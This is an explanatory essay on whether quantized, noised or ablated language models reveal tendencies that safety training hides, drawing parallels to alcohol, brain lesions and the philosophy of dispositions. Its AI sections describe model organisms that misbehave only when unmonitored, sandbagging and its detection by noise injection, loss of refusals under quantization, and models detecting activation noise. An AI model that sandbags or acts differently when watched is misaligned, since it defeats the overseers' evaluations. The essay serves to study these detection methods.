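# Do perturbed or degraded language models reveal dispositions that safety training conceals?

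## What is a perturbed model, and what might safety training conceal?

A large language model writes text by using billions of stored numbers, called weights, to compute which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Developers train the chat assistants built on such models to decline harmful requests. A perturbed model is one whose weights or internal activity someone has then changed without further training on examples, for instance by rounding the weights to save memory or adding random noise to them. Perturbed models sometimes stay fluent but refuse less. One possible explanation is that safety training had hidden tendencies the model already had. Other explanations are possible, and telling them apart requires knowing how developers make an assistant and how researchers measure its refusals.

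### From base model to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. The developer runs a huge body of books, web pages and code through the model and adjusts its weights to raise the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the term "base model" for a model that has had only this training. A base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, since both occur on the web.

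Marks and colleagues explain that one can get a pretrained model to act somewhat like an assistant by formatting its input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", so that the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. Post-training builds this behaviour into the weights. Developers train the model on many such dialogues so that helpful and accurate replies become more probable and harmful ones less so. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful behaviour.

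*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the version with 32 billion weights, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. The reasoning model's post-training had three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward strengthens the good ones. Material on refusing can be a small part of post-training. In a related recipe that *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, the safety dataset CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of the 2.1 million sample answers and 2,203 of the 150,000 preference pairs.

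Safety behaviour also depends on training examples without a safety label. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-weight reasoning model had a combined safety score of 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 65.3 after preference training and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. The score rose to 83.6 after they extended the reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same data, whose main targets they list as mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

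It is less clear what safety training changes inside the model. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as small, targeted adjustments to the weights that discourage dangerous output without affecting general usefulness. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that the base version of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, already contains a working refusal circuit, a set of connected components that supports refusing. It also reports that this circuit changed during safety training, ending with a similarity of about 0.60 to the original. According to *ShallowDefend* (2026), which draws on earlier work, safety-trained models differ from their base models almost only in the first few tokens of a reply, where a refusal would begin.

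The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds evidence, in selected models, that some post-training alters refusals more readily than it alters knowledge and reasoning. It does not conclude that safety training leaves the underlying base model unchanged, and it says no one has shown that post-training affects only style.

### How researchers count refusals

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to get harmful output that an evaluator judges successful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on testing models with such attempts and found the attack success rate in 66. The attack may be a cleverly worded prompt or a change to the model itself.

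The evaluator is often just a list of phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts an answer as a successful attack if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, has at least ten characters and does not begin with an error message. This check is free and always gives the same result for the same answer, but it can count a damaged model's gibberish as a successful attack, because gibberish contains no refusal phrases either. The usual alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads each answer and decides whether the attack succeeded.

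Suppose a perturbed model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60, gives real help with 25 and produces nonsense for the other 15. Its refusal rate is 60%. A phrase list puts the attack success rate at 40%, and a competent judge puts it at 25%. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) deals with this by counting invalid answers separately. When its authors rounded the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a common method, safe answers fell by 2.6 percentage points, and nearly half of that loss went to invalid answers and not to harmful ones. (The standard deviations were about three points, so the example is better as bookkeeping than as proof of an effect.)

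Measured attack success depends on the evaluator, and judge models can be inaccurate. Wan and colleagues scored the same 1,040 answers with eight evaluators, including judge models and a phrase list, and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. The choice of evaluator can also reverse which model looks more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a case in which a rule-based evaluator put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judge models with 6,642 human labels and found that accuracy often fell close to chance when attacks distorted the text or the answers came from a model unfamiliar to the judge. Its sample included only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded easy refusals and made the judges look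 worse than they would on an ordinary mix of answers.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, had a second judge model relabel 11,470 answers. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of them, and using the second judge's labels overturned none of the ten cases where refusals had dropped by ten points or more while text quality held roughly steady. So a fifty-point shift after a perturbation very probably comes from the model, though a three-point shift may come from the evaluator.

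### Four ways to perturb a model

A row of four weights might be (0.82, −0.31, 0.07, 1.46). The model multiplies each of four incoming signals by the matching weight and adds the products. A real model does this for an enormous number of rows at every token.

Quantization stores the weights at lower precision. Rounding to steps of 0.5 turns the row into (1.0, −0.5, 0.0, 1.5). Fuzzing adds random noise, which in the table below is 0.05, −0.02, 0.11 and −0.08. Pruning permanently sets some weights to zero, here the smallest one, though some methods remove whole units. The last two columns give the row's output for two sets of incoming signals.

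| Version | Weights | Output for (1, 1, 1, 1) | Output for (1, −2, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (0.82, −0.31, 0.07, 1.46) | 2.04 | 0.05 |
| Quantized | (1.0, −0.5, 0.0, 1.5) | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Noised | (0.87, −0.33, 0.18, 1.38) | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Pruned | (0.82, −0.31, 0.00, 1.46) | 1.97 | −0.02 |

Rounding barely changes the output for the first set of signals. For the second, it makes the output ten times as large, even though no weight moved by more than 0.19, because the rounding errors happen to line up with the signals. A perturbation can therefore have little effect on the responses to most prompts and disrupt the responses to a few, so a good average score is weak evidence about any one behaviour.

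In practice, a four-bit format offers 16 levels, and the usual methods set the step size separately for each small group of weights. Seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at four bits. Rounding a model by a given method produces the same result every time, whereas a researcher who adds random noise can redraw it to make a hundred different perturbed copies and sample from each. Researchers can also add noise to the activations, the signals passing through the model, as well as to the weights.

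Ablation requires more knowledge of the model than rounding or adding random noise, which change weights regardless of their function. A researcher first looks for a component or pattern of activity that accompanies some behaviour, such as a pattern that is strong when the model refuses and weak when it complies. The researcher then subtracts that pattern from the model's activity wherever it appears and leaves the rest in place.

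Quantization is by far the most common of the four. Kadadekar calls it part of the default way to deploy models locally or on a tight budget, using either the GGUF formats common on personal machines or the four-bit AWQ and GPTQ formats. Developers also prune models to make them smaller. Deliberate noise is a research tool, although Liu and colleagues list hardware faults among the things that can disturb a model in a similar way. Ablation is also mainly a research tool, but anyone who can download a model's weights can alter them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) gives this as one reason to test models with changes to their weights and activations as well as with difficult prompts.

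### What "concealed" can mean

Suppose a perturbed copy of a model responds to a set of prompts differently from the intact model. The question is whether the intact model already had a disposition towards the new behaviour, and whether safety training kept that disposition from showing. A disposition here is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. The question is still ambiguous, because at least four different things might be hidden.

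Safety training might conceal a goal. In *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) trained a version of Meta's LLaMA-13B to pursue money when it could get away with it. In one scenario, the model runs smart-home devices and can sell the customers' data. It picks "don't sell" if the prompt states that the company monitors data access closely, and "sell" otherwise. Such a model is called a model organism, meaning that researchers trained it to have a known flaw so they could test whether detection methods find it. If noise makes the model pick "sell" even under close monitoring, that is evidence about the policy behind its good behavior, but not about whether it is better at mathematics than it shows.

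A withheld ability is different from a concealed disposition. The UK's AI Security Institute had a red team train models to sandbag, or deliberately score below their ability, by imitating weaker models. If noise raises such a model's mathematics score, the model evidently had the ability already. The higher score doesn't show why the ability stayed hidden, since a model prompted to underperform could show the same rise without having any goal of its own.

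Safety training might also conceal knowledge that developers meant to remove. "Unlearning" is training intended to delete dangerous facts, and *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* tests it by changing weights and activations. If a model trained to forget how to grow a dangerous microbe answers correctly again after someone alters its weights, the training did not delete the facts. But the intact model was not necessarily sandbagging, because it may have been unable to access those facts on any ordinary prompt.

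The last and plainest sense is willingness to follow harmful instructions. Kadadekar tested a small Llama 3.2 model in GPTQ format and found that its refusal rate on harmful requests was 68 points lower than before quantization, while its score on one measure of text quality was about eight points higher. This compliance is not evidence of a secret aim, because post-training openly teaches models to follow instructions. Some observations bear on two senses. A noised model that gives correct directions for making a poison shows both willingness and knowledge, but its answer is not evidence about its goals.

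### Why deception might fail first

The idea of perturbing a model to learn what it hides comes partly from interrogation. Clymer and colleagues cite a CIA report, published in 1993, on using sedatives to "disrupt defensive patterns" in suspects, and they asked whether something similar would work on a language model. They built pairs of models, one consistently benign and one that misbehaved only when it was unlikely to be caught, and added a random vector to the activations at a middle layer of each. They called this intoxicating the model, and researchers have also called it "getting the model drunk". They suspected whichever model's choices shifted further towards misconduct.

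At a June 2024 hackathon on detecting deception, held by the research groups Apart and Apollo, a team led by Cam Tice added noise to model weights to catch sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. Kran and Vaidheeswaran (2024) report in *Finding Deception in Language Models* that the team assumed sandbagging is a more complex task than showing one's true ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues were more cautious in the workshop abstract that followed, *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, writing that strategic underperformance "may add a level of complexity" and so may be less stable under perturbation than the ability it hides. Clymer and colleagues similarly suggest that a model hiding its goals by faking good behaviour has a harder problem to solve, because it must also work out whether it has a good opportunity to misbehave.

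The hypothesis predicts that as noise increases, an honest model's accuracy only falls, while a sandbagging model's accuracy rises before it falls. Noise tests look for that rise. For example, suppose a correct answer takes five internal steps, hiding it takes three more, and each step survives the noise with probability *p*. An honest model answers correctly with probability *p*⁵. A sandbagging model answers correctly only when the first five steps survive and at least one of the other three fails, which has probability *p*⁵(1 − *p*³). Without noise, *p* is 1, so the honest model answers correctly 100% of the time and the sandbagging model 0%. At *p* = 0.9, the honest model answers correctly 59% of the time and the sandbagging model 16%. At *p* = 0.5, both answer correctly about 3% of the time.

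The steps in this illustration are invented. Besides the assumption about complexity, the calculation assumes that when concealment breaks down, the model gives the honest answer rather than some other output. The same reasoning extends to quantization, since coarse rounding also disturbs every step of a computation.

Behaviour that emerges from a perturbed model thus has three candidate explanations: a revealed disposition, a lost restraint or a new fault.

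## What do alcohol and brain injury reveal about people?

Nineteenth-century neurologists faced a similar choice of explanations when a patient with a damaged brain began to do something new. Between 1874 and 1876, the English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson gave an influential answer based on the philosopher Herbert Spencer's idea that the nervous system evolved in layers, with the higher centres growing out of the lower ones. According to the review *Neurodevelopmental and environmental hypotheses of negative symptoms of schizophrenia*, Jackson concluded that disease of the highest centres causes both negative symptoms, which are losses of function, and positive symptoms, which are new activity. He thought function was lost because the higher centres no longer worked, and that the new activity came from the lower centres emerging.

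A stroke can weaken a leg, because the brain can no longer drive it properly, and also exaggerate its knee jerk, because the brain can no longer damp the reflex. The spinal circuit behind the knee jerk was there before the stroke. Jackson thought much the same of mental illness. He reasoned that destroyed tissue does nothing, so any elaborate new behaviour must come from the tissue that is still healthy.

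If Jackson's release account were always right, every positive symptom would be evidence about the intact brain. His contemporary Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard disagreed. *Brown-Séquard* describes his view that a lesion irritates the brain, and that this irritation can stop or start activity in distant parts. New behaviour, on his view, would be a product of the damage. Neither account covers every case, and Jackson himself explained epileptic seizures as abnormal discharges from diseased grey matter, which is closer to Brown-Séquard's view than to release.

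The layered picture also had a moral appeal. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of electrical brain stimulation, describes how the Victorian middle class prized the will's control over lust and disorder, and how writers of the time applied this ideal to the brain. The anatomy behind the knee jerk is well established, but it doesn't imply that a drunken insult comes from a lower layer in the same way.

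### Alcohol and the strongest cue

Many people believe that alcohol acts like a temporary version of Jackson's lesion, removing the upper layer and exposing the drinker's real character. Disinhibition theory, a more careful version from psychology, holds that inhibiting forces normally keep a person's aggressive tendencies in check and that alcohol chemically weakens those forces.

In 1990 the psychologists Claude Steele and Robert Josephs proposed a different mechanism, alcohol myopia. Alcohol reduces how much information a person can process at once, so the drinker attends to whatever is most immediate and obvious and loses track of weaker or more distant considerations. *Alcohol Myopia Revisited* describes this as narrowed attention to competing cues, some of which prompt an act while others discourage it. Behaviour changes most when the two kinds of cue conflict and one is much more noticeable.

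Suppose a stranger shoves a man in a bar. If the man is sober, he weighs the shove against the prospect of a night in a police cell and walks away. If he is drunk, he attends to the shove, which is more immediate, and throws a punch. Now suppose a friend is loudly telling him to leave it. The friend may be the strongest cue in the room, and drink could then make the man more docile than he would have been sober. As *The Chicago Health and Life Experiences of Women Couples Study* summarises the theory of aggression, alcohol makes aggression more likely when the cues favour it and may reduce it when the cues are neutral or discouraging.

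*Alcohol myopia and condom use* (MacDonald, Fong and colleagues, 2000) compares the two theories. Disinhibition predicts that intoxicated people will take risks whatever their surroundings, while myopia predicts that the cues around them will matter. PsyBlog's *What Alcohol Does to Your Mind* reports a case where a cue did matter, in which drinkers said they would be less likely to have unprotected sex when their hand bore a stamp reading "AIDS KILLS". Cues also affect how kind drinkers are. In *The Helpful Drunkard* (1985), Steele, Critchlow and Liu found that intoxicated people helped more with a dull task than sober people did, but only when they had both a strong prompt to help and a strong reason to refuse.

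The narrowing also occurs without alcohol. *Taming the white bear* describes studies in which dieters did a demanding mental task near food. They ate more than usual when the food was the most prominent thing in the room, and less than usual when reminders of their diet were. Distraction therefore doesn't simply expose a suppressed appetite, because the same distraction can also help people keep to their diet.

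According to the myopia theory, how alcohol changes a person's behaviour depends on the setting. If alcohol instead revealed a true self, a fixed hidden character, it should push that person's behaviour the same way in every setting. A drunken insult shows how the speaker reacts to a provocation when little else competes for attention. That reaction is a real but conditional disposition, and so is the generosity the same speaker may show an hour later to a friend in tears.

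Beliefs about alcohol also affect behaviour. *Harmful Alcohol Use* cites placebo experiments in which people acted aggressively when they only thought they had been drinking. *The effect of beliefs about alcohol's acute effects on alcohol priming* measured how long people needed to stop an action they had already begun. Among those who had first received a script about alcohol's effects, the time rose from 217 milliseconds after a placebo to 247 after alcohol. Among those who had received a control script, it did not rise (209 and 202). Part of what looks like chemical disinhibition may therefore be people acting the way they believe drunk people act. Moss (2016) credits the anthropologists MacAndrew and Edgerton (1969) with the most vivid demonstration that drunken behaviour varies both between people and within the same person.

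The change may also be smaller than drinkers believe. For *An Experimental Investigation of Drunk Personality Using Self and Observer Reports* (2017), Winograd, Steinley and colleagues brought 156 people into a laboratory in small groups of friends. Some groups drank vodka and soda until their blood alcohol reached about 0.09%, roughly the legal driving limit in most of the United States, and others had no alcohol. Cameras recorded the groups as they did puzzles and discussed questions. The drinkers rated themselves as changed on all five of the broad traits that personality psychologists measure, but trained observers who watched the recordings saw a reliable difference only in extraversion. This result fits the myopia theory, because games and conversation among friends encourage people to be sociable and give them almost no reason to be cruel. For the same reason, the study can't show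 what the drinkers would do after an insult.

### Biased impulses and failed stops

Racial stereotypes are a good test case for psychologists because most people know them, many don't want to act on them, and a computer can time the conflict in milliseconds. *Stereotype Activation and Control of Race Bias* (Bartholow, Dickter and Sestir, 2006) reports two experiments designed to separate the impulse to stereotype from the ability to stop it. The participants, all White adults aged 21 to 30, drank a placebo, a moderate dose of alcohol or a high dose.

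In the first experiment, each participant saw a photograph of a Black or White face and then a word, and pressed a key to say whether the word could ever describe that person. People answered faster when the word fitted a stereotype. After a White face, for example, they took 655 milliseconds to accept a word from the stereotype of White people and 698 to accept one from the stereotype of Black people. This difference in speed was used to measure how readily stereotypes came to mind, and alcohol had no detectable effect on it among the 42 participants analysed, 14 at each dose.

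The second experiment added a signal a quarter of a second after each word. A green arrow on 75% of trials meant participants should answer as before, and a red X on the rest meant they should not press anything. Failures to stop averaged 1.0 per person on the placebo, 2.2 on the moderate dose and 4.38 on the high dose. In the high-dose group, more of these failures came when the word fitted the stereotype, and alcohol reliably increased failures only on those trials. Alcohol also shrank a slow brain wave that was larger when people stopped successfully than when they failed.

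So alcohol weakened restraint and left the impulse unchanged. However, the groups had only 13 to 15 people each, and Bartholow, Dickter and Sestir warn that their many comparisons of brain signals raise the risk of a chance finding. They also say that the experiments don't directly measure prejudice, and that a strongly motivated drinker can largely overcome alcohol's effect on stopping a response. Almost anyone who has absorbed the stereotype would show the faster responses, including someone who rejects it. Alcohol exposed an association that sober participants also had, and that was already visible in the placebo group's response times.

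*Intoxicated prejudice* (Loersch, Bartholow and colleagues, 2015) provides better evidence for the idea that drink reveals attitudes. In the study, 53 non-Black participants drank alcohol, a placebo or plain tonic water. They then took an implicit association test, which infers an attitude from how quickly someone sorts names and words into paired categories. About 15 minutes later, they answered direct questions about their negative feelings and past behaviour towards Black people and interracial couples. Alcohol did not raise the average level of prejudice on either measure. On the direct questions, where 9 was the most negative answer, the alcohol group averaged 1.96, the placebo group 1.85 and the tonic group 2.05.

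Alcohol did change how the two measures related. The test predicted drinkers' stated attitudes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.55, but the correlation was close to zero in the other groups. Loersch and colleagues infer that drinkers answered with whatever evaluation came to mind first, while sober people brought in other considerations. This is a modest version of *in vino veritas*, since the drinkers' answers tracked something about them that sober people's answers did not.

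The drunken answers were not necessarily truer. Some questions were about feelings towards a group and others were about past conduct, and a person can dislike a group but have behaved politely towards it for years. Among the drinkers, answers to the two sets of questions correlated at 0.84, against 0.41 in the tonic group and 0.03 in the placebo group. The drinkers seem to have answered both sets from the same gut feeling, which is probably a worse guide to past conduct than memory. The design is also flawed, because the association test always came first and may have brought to mind the attitudes that the drinkers later reported.

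### Separating control from bias

A count of biased errors can't show whether bias grew or control weakened. Process dissociation, which the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced in 1991 to study memory, uses simple algebra to estimate the two separately. Payne (2005), in *Conceptualizing Control in Social Cognition*, explains how to use it with the weapon identification task. A Black or White face appears briefly, followed by a picture of a gun or a hand tool. The participant should ignore the face and press a key for "gun" or "tool", usually within about half a second.

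Let *C* be the probability that the participant controls the response, which means answering according to the object. Let *A* be the probability that, when control fails, the participant gives the answer that fits the stereotype. When a Black face precedes a gun, the stereotype and the right answer agree. The participant can be right through control, or can be right by luck when control fails and the stereotype supplies the answer:

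*P*(correct) = *C* + *A*(1 − *C*)

When a Black face precedes a tool, the two conflict. The participant wrongly presses "gun" only if control fails and the stereotype takes over:

*P*(biased error) = *A*(1 − *C*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves *C*. Dividing the biased error rate by 1 − *C* then gives *A*. The table below uses invented figures for one person tested sober and drunk.

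| State | Correct when bias and answer agree | Biased errors when they conflict | Control *C* | Bias *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 |
| Drunk | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.72 − 0.48 = 0.24 | 0.48 / 0.76 = 0.63 |

In this calculation, a loss of control explains nearly all of the rise in biased errors from 30% to 48%, because *C* halved and *A* barely moved. When drunk, this person also mistook more guns for tools (28%, up from 20%, in the first column), and those errors go against the stereotype. An observer who recorded only the offensive mistakes would miss these errors and could read the loss of control as a surge of hidden prejudice.

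A person who guesses blindly between two keys when control fails has an *A* of 0.50, so an *A* of 0.60 is a mild bias. A large drop in control can turn that bias into many more biased errors.

*Alcohol Effects on Performance Monitoring and Adjustment* (Bartholow, Henry and colleagues, 2012) found the same pattern in 67 adults who did 384 trials of this task. Control was 0.59 in the alcohol group, 0.75 in a group that knowingly drank no alcohol and 0.80 in the placebo group. Automatic bias did not differ reliably between the groups (0.55, 0.58 and 0.57, in the same order).

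*C* would also fall if alcohol simply blurred drinkers' vision, so that they couldn't tell a drill from a pistol. Payne says that *C* measures how well people distinguish the objects and does not by itself identify the mental process responsible. But Bartholow, Henry and colleagues also asked participants after every trial whether their answer had been right. Counting only the trials where participants were sure, the drinkers recognised 87% of their errors, against 72% for those who knew they were sober and 81% for the placebo group. The drinkers evidently saw the object well enough to know they had pressed the wrong key.

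After a mistake, the placebo group became less susceptible to interference from the faces, but the drinkers did not. A brain signal that normally follows an error was also much smaller in the drinkers, and a statistical model linked both differences to a drop in negative mood. The drinkers knew they had made mistakes but seem to have minded less. If so, the restraint that alcohol weakens depends partly on caring about mistakes.

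The equations' most disputed assumption is that control and bias operate independently. Payne defends it by citing experiments in which forcing people to answer quickly lowers *C* without changing *A*, and warning them about stereotypes raises *A* without changing *C*. A rival approach, signal detection theory, assumes a single stream of evidence and a threshold for saying "gun". It often fits the same data but gives the numbers a different meaning. A dissertation by Laukenmann describes the processes behind the bias as still debated. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* notes that the usual effect of the faces was absent in one replication attempt, where most participants were not White. The drop in control under alcohol is therefore easier to trust than any particular account of what *A* measures.

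Ageing also weakens inhibition, though more slowly than alcohol does. Von Hippel, Silver and Lynch (2000), in *Stereotyping against your will*, compared 36 adults aged 18 to 25 with 35 aged 65 to 95, as Ohio State University's *Older People Are More Prejudiced* reports. Each participant read about either Jamal, a student-athlete, or John, an honours student. The researchers chose the names to suggest a Black and a White student. Both students gave identical answers to a series of personal questions, according to *Older people can't help being prejudiced*. Only the younger adults could set the stereotype aside when told to. The older adults also scored as more prejudiced, and differences in the ability to inhibit information statistically accounted for both results.

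An alternative explanation is that people born before 1935 grew up with harsher attitudes, which a comparison of two generations at one moment can't exclude. Stewart, von Hippel and Radvansky, in *Age, Race, and Implicit Prejudice* (2009), used process dissociation to test this and found that older White adults had less control over their automatic associations than younger ones, but that the associations themselves were no stronger. A harsher upbringing should have produced stronger associations, so this result favours the inhibition explanation. Von Hippel and colleagues also found that the older adults reported a stronger wish than the young to control their prejudice, and anyone who claims that age revealed what they were really like has to discount that wish.

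### A tumour and a truth drug

Brain injury can change behaviour much more drastically. *From Neuroscience to Law* describes a case that the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published in 2003. A 40-year-old man with no record of sexual interest in children began to collect pornography, some of it involving children, and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter, for which a court convicted him. He later went to hospital with a headache, where he propositioned nurses, struggled to balance and seemed unconcerned that he had urinated on himself. A scan showed a tumour displacing his right orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets that helps regulate impulses. After surgeons removed the tumour, he regained bodily control, completed a treatment programme and went home. A year later the headaches came back and he began collecting pornography in secret. The tumour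 had regrown, and the symptoms subsided again after a second operation.

The behaviour appeared with the tumour, disappeared with it and returned with it, which is strong evidence that the tumour caused the behaviour. But the timing doesn't show whether the tumour created the attraction or stopped the man from suppressing one he had always had, because the behaviour would have come and gone at the same times in either case. *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia* allows for the second possibility, describing the case as a loss of impulse control that could have expressed an underlying orientation.

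The question has to be settled by evidence other than timing. In this case, that includes the man's earlier record, his own denial of any such interest and the other changes that accompanied the behaviour. He had lost restraint in many ways at once, including in his conduct towards adults. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, reviewed 64 cases of this kind and argues that they look more like general impulsivity or hypersexuality than a true change of sexual interest. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* lists the other symptoms in nineteen cases, and they are similarly broad. One patient with a benign frontal tumour also swore compulsively, exposed himself and became irritable. Joyal's reading is the more likely one for most of these patients, though it leaves open what impulses they had been restraining before. *Acquired Pedophilia*, a set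 of expert consensus guidelines, describes the mechanism as still unknown.

From the 1920s on, police and psychiatrists used drugs, first scopolamine and later barbiturates such as sodium amytal, to loosen the restraint of suspects and patients. They hoped that a drowsy, talkative person would be unable to keep up a lie. *Narcoanalysis and Truth* (1951), by Redlich, Ravitz and Dession, tested this idea on nine volunteers. The volunteers told one experimenter about a shameful episode from their past and then made up a story to hide it. A second experimenter questioned them while they were under sodium amytal. Those whom the researchers judged psychologically healthy could generally keep to the false story. Those with neurotic tendencies confessed more easily, but they also mixed in fantasy, and some admitted to things they had never done.

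Only nine people were tested, but the drug failed to draw out some true secrets and produced some false ones, and the people who talked most freely were also the ones who made things up. The CIA report on sedatives that Clymer and colleagues cited similarly concluded that barbiturates might sometimes help an interrogator, but that even in the best conditions the output would contain deception, fantasy and garbled speech. An interrogator may learn something from a confession that can be checked against a hidden weapon or a bank record, but otherwise has no way to tell a true confession from an invented one.

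### Is the impulse more one's own than the restraint?

If alcohol does release an impulse the drinker had all along, many people would say that the impulse is the real person and that restraint was hiding it. *The True Self* (Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, 2017) reviews research on such judgments and reports that people tend to see whatever they consider morally good as the true self, even when they are judging someone else.

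In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), Newman, Bloom and Knobe had participants read about a man who is attracted to other men and who believes, as a Christian, that acting on the attraction would be wrong. Liberal participants were more inclined than conservative ones to call the attraction his true self. Both groups were given the same facts about which part was impulse and which was restraint, so those facts can't explain the disagreement. It is odd, then, that people call a drunken slur someone's real opinion, because they usually resist treating the bad part of a person as the true self. They may be expressing distrust of the speaker more than a theory of the self.

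These studies describe how people use the idea of a true self, but they don't settle whether there is a better way to use it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. Frankfurt held that such an addict identifies with the wish to abstain, so he acts against his will when the stronger craving moves him. By that standard, the older adults' effort to be fair in von Hippel's experiment is more their own than the stereotype they fail to suppress.

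Restraint does not always reflect a person's real self better than impulse does. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. He learned that principle from a slaveholding society, and his friendship with Jim keeps him from acting on it. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder use the example in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999) to argue that neither reflection nor impulse is the real self by default. On their view, an attitude belongs more deeply to a person the better it fits with the rest of what that person believes and wants. A drunken insult would then reveal a good deal about the speaker if they also avoid the people it was aimed at and laugh at jokes about them, and very little if nothing else in their life resembles it.

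## How can a revealed disposition be told from a new fault?

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, so its fragility can't consist in anything it has done. Philosophers have long tried to say what such a disposition is, and their examples of wires and glasses raise the same problem as perturbed models without the question of hidden motives. The obvious proposal is that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the simple conditional analysis, which holds that an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do it in those conditions.

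The analysis fails because an object's behaviour under test can differ from its disposition. A researcher therefore cannot tell whether a model is disposed to help with a poison just by asking it for help and reading the reply.

### Masks, finks and mimics

Johnston (1992), in *How To Speak of The Colors*, describes a glass cup with packing inside it. When something hits an ordinary glass cup, a few molecular bonds break, the cup deforms, and then many more bonds break and it shatters. The packing stops the cup from deforming, so it survives the blow. The cup is still fragile, because the same blow would shatter it without the packing. A mask, like the packing, stops a disposition from showing without removing it.

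In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published a different counterexample. He imagined a device, the electro-fink, attached to a dead wire. The device senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live, so the wire would carry current if touched, even though it is dead when nothing touches it. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead when touched. Lewis points out in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that a fast circuit breaker does much the same. In a fink case, the conditions that should trigger a disposition remove it or create it.

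The third kind of counterexample is a mimic, which behaves as if it had a disposition that it lacks. In Johnston's example, a gold chalice isn't fragile, but an angel has decided to shatter it if anyone drops it. Handfield and Bird's example, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, is an iron cooking pot with a grenade attached. A hard enough blow would set off the grenade and break the pot, but nobody would call the iron fragile.

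In a language model, safety training is the obvious candidate for a mask. If it is one, the base model's harmful tendencies are still there, the training suppresses them like the packing in the cup, and noise weakens that suppression. But noise could also work like the grenade, by making the model produce output that only looks like misconduct.

Finks are a risk too, because a perturbation test changes the model and could give the noised copy a tendency to misbehave that the intact model never had. A model that can detect noise could also, in principle, treat it as a signal to behave differently. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) found that the open model Olmo3.1-32B could locate such a disturbance with high accuracy, although it rarely reported one when asked. (Dropout switches off randomly chosen units.) The experiment doesn't show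 any model behaving differently because of the noise it detected.

On Lewis's account, a disposition needs a causal basis, an intrinsic property of the object that joins with the trigger to cause the response. A fragile glass's basis is its molecular structure. The glass is fragile if it has such a property and would break if it were struck and kept that property long enough. Lewis also describes a glass that loses its original basis for fragility when struck and immediately gains a different one. This glass breaks, but the break doesn't display the fragility it had before.

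An intact model might have a faint tendency to give harmful help, while its damaged copy gives harmful help for an unrelated reason. To show that the damage revealed a disposition, researchers therefore need evidence that the mechanism producing the behaviour in the damaged copy was already present in the intact model, not just that the two models behave similarly.

### Does safety training mask a disposition or replace it?

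Johnston defines a mask as something extrinsic to the object, as packing is to the cup it protects. Safety training doesn't fit this definition because it permanently alters the model's own weights. One can therefore object that it replaces a harmful disposition with a harmless one rather than masking it.

Handfield and Bird compare two men, Joon and Jim. Joon is lactose intolerant, but he can drink milk if he adds the enzyme lactase, which masks his intolerance. Jim can drink milk because his body makes lactase. It would be absurd to say that Jim is also intolerant and that his own lactase masks it. Handfield and Bird conclude that an object with a lasting, intrinsic obstacle to some behaviour isn't disposed to that behaviour. By the same reasoning, a safety-trained model that reliably refuses has no disposition to comply. Damaging it until it complies would create that disposition, just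 as disabling Jim's lactase production would make him lactose intolerant, not reveal that he already was.

Other philosophers accept intrinsic masks. Ashwell, in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010), argues that anyone who believes in finks and masks should accept intrinsic ones. Lewis allows that a glass could be disposed both to break and not to break when struck, as long as the disposition to break would vanish on impact. Handfield and Bird reply that such a view needs a principled reason for treating one of the opposed dispositions as the one that counts. This privileging problem, as they call it, is a fair challenge to anyone who says that the base model's behaviour is the real one and the assistant's is a mask.

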